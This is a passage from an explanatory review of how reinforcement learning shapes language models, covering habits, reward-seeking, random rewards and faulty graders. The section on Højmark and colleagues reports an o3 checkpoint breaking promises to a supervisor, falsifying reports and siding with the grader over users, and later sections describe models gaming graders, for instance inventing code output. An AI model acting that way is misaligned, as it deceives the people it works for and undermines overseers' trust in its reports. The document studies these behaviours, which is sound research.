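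Lu and colleagues put the idea to practical use. They started with *diffusion planners*, which generate a whole future path by gradually removing noise from a random one. These planners perform well but often take more than a tenth of a second per decision, even on a good graphics processor. The new method, Habi, trains a small network to propose similar actions without planning:

loss = error in reproducing the planner's action + β × divergence

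During training, one part of the network receives the situation and the planner's action, while another receives only the situation. The divergence term, weighted by β, pulls the second part towards the first. In use, the network receives only the situation, generates about five actions and takes the one a learned critic rates highest. It makes more than 800 decisions a second on a laptop, and its scores are comparable to the planner's and sometimes higher. Even without the critic, it did better than plain imitation of the planner on every task compared.

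These tests measured speed and score, but none of them devalued a reward. The critic's ratings come from past data, so we should expect Habi to keep choosing actions for a reward that no longer counts until someone retrains it. Habits have the same drawback in the theory of Daw and colleagues.

### Does reward become the aim?

An agent that adapts to a change must be aiming at something, but not necessarily at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that training by reward usually won't produce such agents.

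In its main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press changes the network so that whatever led the robot to put the trash away becomes more likely in similar situations. The robot may later become capable enough to work out that the button produces reward, but its training has strengthened behaviour directed at trash, and the robot has no reason yet to want the button pressed.

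Turner disputes the objection that training should select agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that head for red objects score as well as agents that care about their score. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

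Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, so an agent trained with one should end up pressing its own reward button if that yields the most reward. These proofs assume that the agent tries every action often enough, and Turner points out that real agents don't. Similarly, a person who has never tried a highly rewarding drug isn't compelled to seek it out. An agent that cares about tidy rooms might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would teach it to care about something else.

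Turner added in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as the basic REINFORCE algorithm described earlier and PPO, a popular variant that limits how far each update can move the policy. The essay also makes a weaker claim about any algorithm that uses reward to compute its updates, namely that reward changes the agent and designers shouldn't read it as a description of what the agent will value.

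The argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking in agents that plan with an explicit reward function. These agents compare plans by their predicted reward, so they are designed to pursue reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that real systems resemble it. A planner that scores plans with learned value estimates pursues outcomes with high estimated value, which may not have high true reward.

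Critics also point out that limiting the claim to policy gradient methods doesn't settle what the trained network does. A policy gradient method could have trained the two-lever network, yet the network adjusts its choices to whichever lever currently gives reward. In that narrow setting, it is hard to say what it could be pursuing other than reward.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model can already write reasoning such as "the tests only check the output format". If such reasoning earns higher scores, reinforcement learning will make it more common. Turner acknowledged in the essay that its analysis did not cover the effect of this earlier training. Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a full reward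 optimizer.

The reply about red objects also fails if the reward does not always match the intended task during training. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 have a faulty grader that rewards the wrong answer. An agent that does what its designers want scores 95, and an agent that works out what each grader rewards scores 100. Selection then favours the second agent, if training can produce it.

### Testing whether a language model follows its grader

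In training, a model that does what its developers want usually behaves like one that does what its grader rewards. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured reward-seeking by how much the models' behaviour changed in response (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

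Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well because a model may recognise the test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example, where it sided with the user. So the researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are reversed. The documents described only what people or graders prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences.

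If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the gap between the copies is

logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A model with a fixed coding habit would write the same way in both cases, for a gap of zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The procedure resembles a contingency test more than a devaluation test, because the grader's approval is worth as much as before and only the way to earn it has changed.

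Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. This growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

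They then used documents about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and it needed the tool to finish the job. The table gives how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

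To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly matched the authority each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

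This is good evidence that beliefs about reward can drive a language model's behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. But the evidence that the effect grows during normal training comes from a single run, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

These experiments also don't show that the late checkpoint is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When it broke its promise, it both finished the task and pleased the grader, so the two aims didn't conflict. The coding styles don't separate these aims either, since the program works in both. One published example comes close to showing it. A user asked for an odd number, a visible note showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and an o3 checkpoint gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues say they picked such examples by hand.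 They also chose a definition that covers models that seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to their weights.

Evidence from a model's internals supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

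### Behaviour that outlasts its purpose

Language models can also keep to a familiar pattern after being told that it no longer fits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models override unusual instructions in mathematics and puzzles and reason conventionally instead, even though they can follow the instructions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) finds that models look for a trick in questions that resemble riddles but have no trick. It attributes this to models responding more to how often a pattern appeared in training than to what the question requires.

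That explanation seems similar to Miller and colleagues' theory of habit, with frequency taking the place of reward. But neither experiment trained a response for a reward and then removed the reward's value. A model that tried to help by correcting an odd instruction it took for a mistake would appear just as resistant to the instruction.

A closer case comes from RLVR, which trains models on automatically checked answers. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) describes a model that learned a shortcut for answering questions about videos while making less use of the video. The researchers added a penalty for the shortcut and trained for the same number of extra steps from three starting points. Their measure of the shortcut ended at 0.60 when they began before it had appeared, but stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88 when they began after it was well established.

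The shortcut therefore persisted, at least for a while, after the conditions that had made it rewarding were gone. This needn't involve a separate habit system, since policy gradient methods are slow to change any policy that is nearly deterministic.

### What nobody has tried yet

An obvious next step from the experiments with rats is to train a language model on ratio and interval schedules and then devalue the reward. No published study appears to have done this. Ordinary training resembles a ratio schedule, because each answer gets its own score and more correct answers earn more reward. To imitate an interval schedule, researchers would have to make the chance of reward depend on the time since the last reward, and give the model a way to track that time.

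The closest experiment varied control over reward instead. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) adapted the yoked design to pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In a two-turn game, one copy had a 90% chance of reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered.

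Both copies then learned a new task, starting only from their weights. On average, the copies with control improved by 4.0 percentage points more than their twins during the test, and they were ahead in all eight pairs. In a follow-up, the twins learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, which suggests that the gap came from the benefit of having control and that lacking it did little harm. This agrees with Maier and Seligman's revised theory of helplessness, although their explanation involves a stress response that a language model doesn't have.

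The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins, which explained much of the advantage. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies in each pair trained on identical answers, written in advance, and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a particular answer. That copy gained 8.7 points more than its twin on a new task, and the advantage appeared in all 16 pairs.

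Rewards that follow one answer push the weights in a consistent direction, while rewards that don't depend on the answers push them back and forth. Schulz leaves open whether control matters for any other reason. The experiments measured how fast a model learns, not whether its behaviour has become a habit.

A direct test of habit has been planned but not run. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose rewarding a language-model agent for particular responses to cues, training one copy briefly and another for a long time. The experimenters would then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it is or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test the agent without feedback.

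If practice builds habits, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and disabling the internal link between cue and response should make it flexible again. If the agent has instead learned poorly which response earns which reward, both copies should keep responding, and disabling the link shouldn't make them flexible. A language model might also produce the first pattern because it learned from text that practice creates habits. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would describe the training history to an untrained copy and see whether it behaves the same way.

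## Why can a language model improve when its rewards are random?

In Schulz's experiments, rewards that didn't depend on a model's answers had little effect on its later learning. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a larger model did much better on a mathematics test after training on random rewards. To see how this could happen, we need to know how the training method turns a reward into a change in the model.

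### From a reward to an update

RLVR needs a program to check answers, for example by comparing the final line with a known solution. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its policy gives the probability of each possible next token.

Many researchers train these models with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question:

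1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).
4. It makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

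Suppose two answers in a group of eight receive a reward of 1 by chance and the other six receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The two rewarded answers get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the other six get −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives random rewards advantages as large as those from a checker that found two correct answers among the eight.

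Random rewards can even update the model more often than real ones. A fair coin gives all eight answers to a question the same reward less than 1% of the time, so almost every question produces an update. With a real checker, questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produce no update.

GRPO also borrows a limit on each update, called *clipping*, from PPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm tries to increase

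min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old one, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old one. At the first update after a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

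### A coin that seemed to teach mathematics

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Rewards for correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. When each answer instead had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

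The score also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. Each group had 16 answers, so at 0.1% only about one group in 63 contains a reward. Standardising the rewards within such a group gives the rewarded answer an advantage of +3.87, so these rare updates are large.

Most other models gained little. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI barely improved or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard competition for American high school students, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended, substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

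Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math more likely to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, even though the model had no way to run it. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. During training, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

More frequent use of code can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, using code in 95.6% of answers would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also improved because it repeated itself less.

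The researchers also tested the role of code directly by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. A training method that strengthens whatever a model already does would therefore help some models and harm others.

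### Does clipping favour likely answers?

None of this explains why random rewards would favour code. Without clipping, the average policy gradient update from random rewards is zero, as it is for any reward the model can't control. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping makes the average update nonzero.

Once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, positive advantages no longer affect it but negative ones still do, so the average push is downwards. Below 0.8 times the old value, the average push is upwards. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities. But it never pulls down a token that starts at 0.85, because the upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down on average as soon as it passes 0.024. Likely tokens should therefore tend to become more likely over many batches.

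To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. They either deleted it from the algorithm or changed one of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. In the main comparison, the model's use of code no longer rose and its performance didn't reliably improve. However, changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model had less opportunity to change. When the researchers deleted clipping and repeated the training with different random seeds, the results varied enormously, and the model improved a lot in some runs. So clipping may make improvement more reliable, but it can't be necessary. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still present clipping as the explanation, and say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect better reasoning.

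In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with it got worse.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping supplies no useful signal. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs. The ordinary part is noise, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A steady push one-seventeenth as large as the noise would therefore have an equal total effect after about 300 updates.

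Clipping clearly affected *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different answers. Entropy fell with clipping, meaning the model became more certain, and rose without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so greater certainty can't be the general explanation. On harder training questions, a model could also become more certain without becoming more accurate.

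Even without clipping, random updates can raise or lower a model's entropy, depending on its starting point. In a simplified case with two possible answers, Chen and colleagues show that small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to models that are already good. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then its updates grew out of control and the score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, made early gains too, although it comes from the same company as Qwen2.5-Math. The smaller, weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B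 gained much less.

Their argument counts how much credit correct answers lose when a coin replaces the checker. If c answers in a group of G are correct, the average loss is

c(G − c) / G

In a group of 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The random variation in the loss shrinks in the same way, which fits the observation that scores fluctuate less during training when the model is already accurate.

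But the formula doesn't explain why a model should improve. A perfect checker would give the correct answers a total credit of c(G − c)/G, measured relative to the group average. Switching to random rewards removes exactly that much credit on average, so correct answers get no credit on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less credit in the switch, but a smaller loss doesn't explain why it would improve.

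### Did the model already know the answers?

Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on questions from MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the main result, that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and argued that leaked test questions caused the gain.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, summarizes the evidence that test problems leaked into Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a new test that couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

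Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs that the model had memorised answers. They measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. During training, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. They interpret this as the model learning to retrieve stored answers in a way that weakens its general command of language. The two perplexities did not diverge in this way for Llama and OLMo.

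Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see where this restored correct answers. The effect stayed strong up to layers 18 to 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower performance on the leaked test by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

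This is good evidence that memorised answers contributed to the gains on MATH-500. But the perplexity measurements came from a model rewarded for *incorrect* answers, and those rewards depend on what the model writes, unlike random rewards. The researchers also counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could start answering a question correctly for other reasons, such as using code or finishing its answer in the expected format.

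Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a test without leaks, and the score still rose slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that better formatting, or abilities the model had not been using, may explain this smaller gain.

### Was the starting score too low?

A model can appear to improve if the test underestimates its initial ability. Chen and colleagues describe an objection by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

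Qwen's starting score depends heavily on the test format. Input to chat models uses markers to separate the user's message from the reply, but a base model may have had little training with them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that adding the official markers substantially lowered the base model's score, so some of the later gain may come from learning the format. A version of Qwen2.5-Math that had already been trained to follow instructions gained very little from random rewards.

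Irrelevant text can also raise the score. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that replacing Qwen's default prompt with one unrelated to the task improved its MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any further training.

These results are a good reason to doubt the size of the original gain. But if training on random rewards leads a model to produce more answers in a usable format, it has had an effect. We still need to know why random rewards would cause this change in one model and not in another.

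### Same answers, same luck, different models

Most of these experiments compare models that wrote different answers, so the random rewards fell on different answers in each. Mao, Yu and colleagues removed this difference in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. The earlier one came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had been trained on another five billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, some of it similar to the arithmetic problems in the test.

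Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues assigned every answer a reward by a coin flip and trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same rewards. They did this with each set of answers and repeated the whole experiment 16 times, with new answers and new coin flips. The updates used no clipping. They then tested the models on 200 new problems:

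| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Each pair of runs trained both checkpoints on the same correct answers, the same mistakes and the same coin-flip rewards, so the rewards couldn't have favoured the later checkpoint. Any systematic difference must come from how each model changes when it gets the same updates.

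The statistics support a narrower conclusion than the table suggests. Only one of six tests the researchers planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the later checkpoint's score changed more than the earlier one's, in either direction, when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers. The planned tests didn't establish that the later checkpoint improved more often.

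The scoring method also matters. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented one. If the program stops reading when a new question begins, the earlier checkpoint does respond to training on random rewards, but it gets worse, falling from 41.5% to an average of 29% or 21%, depending on the answers. The later checkpoint rises from 14.5% to 38% or 39%.

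### The best run and the average run

The run that went from 13.5% to 80% with random rewards wasn't typical. Of the 16 runs in its group, nine ended below their starting score, and the median final score was 11.5%. Without that run, the average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4.

Picking the best of many runs also selects for luck, just as a greedy agent tends to pick an action whose value it overestimates. If 16 runs had no average gain and their final scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best run would still finish about 18 points above the average.

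Choosing a run by its test score also adds information about the correct answers, even if the training had none. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among N finished runs can convey at most log₂ N bits, or 4 bits for 16 runs. Even one bit can make a big difference, because it is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

In another experiment, the average and the best run moved in opposite directions. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in OLMo-2's training, which scored 20.5%, and gave it random rewards on three kinds of prompt. Each row covers 32 runs:

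| Training prompts | Average final score | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic problems | 14.0% | 78.0% |
| A maths instruction followed by random tokens | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Random tokens only | 20.4% | 23.0% |

On real problems, the best run nearly quadrupled its score, but 15 of the 32 runs ended at 5% or below. The averages suggest that random rewards slightly harm arithmetic, though reporting only the best runs would make them seem to teach it.

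The second row is surprising because the prompts contained no problem to solve. They included an instruction to reason and give a final number, which was apparently enough to make the model write as it does for mathematics. The score hardly changed when the prompts contained only random tokens. However, the two kinds of random text also differed in small ways, so the instruction may not be the only reason the results differed.

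### When random rewards begin to help

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints in the usual way, with each model learning from its own answers. These are three of them:

| Checkpoint | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
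| Another 5 billion tokens | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

They describe three stages. At first, rewards of any kind don't help because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Later, correct rewards help a lot and random ones help very little. Finally, some runs with random rewards also succeed. From this, they argue that training with random rewards can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

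The last stage is unstable. Across the 12 checkpoints from the later phase of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Fifteen runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher, but all fell below 50% when the scoring program required the requested answer format, because the models were getting the right numbers more often without following the instructions.

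These experiments also provide evidence about the other explanations. Mao and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the particular answers, though they had seen problems of the same type. In an earlier set of runs, no token ever passed the clipping limits, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four answers gained more than 10 points, including one that went from 16% to 85.5%. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much. A much larger search showed no such difference between group sizes, so the difference here may be due to chance.

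### Where the improvement comes from

The reward can't have told these models which answers were correct. If R is a coin flip and C is whether the answer is correct, their mutual information is zero:

I(R; C | training history, question) = 0

Mao and colleagues also prove the stronger result that replacing the checker with one that marks every right answer wrong would not change the distribution of training runs, because the training never uses the checker. Any improvement must come from the model's existing tendencies, the prompts, the update rule and chance.

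In the basic version of the algorithm, random rewards produce an average update of zero, but the variance of the updates is proportional to the variance of the score, the direction that makes an answer more likely. Random updates are therefore largest in directions where the model's answers already vary. When a model writes code in 65% of its answers, these updates push it both towards and away from code, and a chance series of pushes towards code can make it the model's normal method on hundreds of questions at once. A model that never writes code gets no direct push either way. A policy gradient drifts in the same way when every action earns the same reward, but here some of the equally rewarded choices happen to do better on a test that isn't used in training.

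Random updates that average to zero can still change a model's average behaviour. Suppose a model uses a helpful method 10% of the time, and a random update is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of using it by four. The new probability is either 31% or 3%, so the average rises to 17%. If the model starts at 90%, the same updates lower the average to 83%. Random updates can make a rare but useful method more common on average, even though they don't favour it.

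This effect can't explain why the share of Qwen2.5-Math's answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%, because such random changes would lower the average from that starting point. Clipping could explain the rise, but some runs improve without it. *Checking the Checkers* says the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also warns that almost any reward can look useful on a test released before the model.

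Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that trains on the model's own most common answers and one that uses a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but mostly failed to improve the other models tested. To show that a new reward teaches something, researchers should compare it with random rewards on several families of models and average each result over the same number of runs.

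## Do lucky guesses and faulty graders teach language models to guess?

Most rewards for language models depend partly on how good the answer is and partly on chance or grader error. A program that compares answers with a key may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs, may pass a program that fails on others. Even a grader that never makes a mistake will reward a guess that happens to be right.

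### How grader errors shrink the signal

Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at rate f (false positives) and fails right answers at rate m (false negatives). A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is

(1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

This is the contingency ΔP, with "giving a right answer" as the action. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or J. Every answer, right or wrong, earns at least f on average, so the model can't control that part of the reward, and subtracting the group average removes it.

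If a model gets a question right 25% of the time and the grader has f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. Relative to this average, right answers get +0.525 and wrong ones −0.175. With a perfect grader, they would get +0.75 and −0.25, so the grader's errors shrink both signals to 70%.

If f + m = 1, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the grader is no better than the coin flips of the previous section. If f + m is greater than 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes the model worse.

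Real graders differ a lot on this measure. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one rule-based program failed 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and passed no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model grading the same test passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.50.

### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the formula by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They reversed the unit tests' verdicts at random, with chosen probabilities, and did five training runs at each setting, each with two passes through about 10,000 problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

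| Wrong answers passed (f) | Right answers failed (m) | 1 − f − m | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative.

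Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches. These runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, so they can't establish that. The theory also has an exception for training methods that penalise a model for moving away from its starting version, as many do. With a weaker reward signal, that penalty stops the model at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

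False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes each reward count for more when the grader rarely gives one. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight answers as in this experiment, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is about 0.75 when all the errors are false negatives and about 0.60 when they are all false positives.

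Some models tolerated even more noise in other experiments. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so J alone doesn't predict how a given model will do.

The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group, which reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its true value.

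The model's average test score rose from 0.487 to 0.890 without noise. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it finished within one percentage point of 0.890. It finished two points below that at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points, so the data don't fully support the title.

Reversing the results of individual answers at the same rate leaves J unchanged but seems to do more damage than reversing whole groups. At 10%, the best score averaged 0.864, against 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.900 with no noise. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so their advantages stay at zero. Reversing just one gives it an advantage of −2.65, though it is as good as the others. These false differences cancel out on average, but they add noise to the updates.

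### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong on a question, the grader fails every right answer and passes the wrong answer listed in the key. J is then zero or negative on that question, however accurate the grader is elsewhere.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly incorrect answers. They found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. When they removed the correct answers and trained the model again, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

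The average damage across several tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 human-written examples of turning questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

An algorithm can compensate for random errors if it has an estimate of how common they are. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates f and m and adjusts the updates, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Zhu and Kang found that such corrections didn't make up for wrong answer keys, whose errors depend on the question.

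### Errors that favour one kind of wrong answer

Random errors give every wrong answer the same average reward, f. If a grader instead passes every answer with some feature, the model can learn to produce that feature.

Suppose a grader passes every answer that contains the word "python" and grades all other answers correctly. If 2% of the model's wrong answers contain the word, f is 0.02 and J is 0.98, so the grader looks almost perfect. But an answer with "python" always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 1 only when it is correct, perhaps 20% of the time at first. Training therefore makes "python" more common, and f rises towards 1.

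Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment on sums with decimal numbers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. These are their scores afterwards:

| The grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
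| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "python", the models learned to write code they couldn't run and to make up its output. With "Certainly", they added the word and then solved the problem as usual. Once every answer contained "Certainly", every answer earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving.

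Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases, each in its own run. The result depended mainly on how common the phrase was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right answers. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of the early outputs and tended to accompany wrong answers. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and only 2% of its answers were right. "Let me verify" was similarly associated with wrong answers but was in only 5.9% of outputs. In that run, the model stopped using the phrase and got 89% of answers right.

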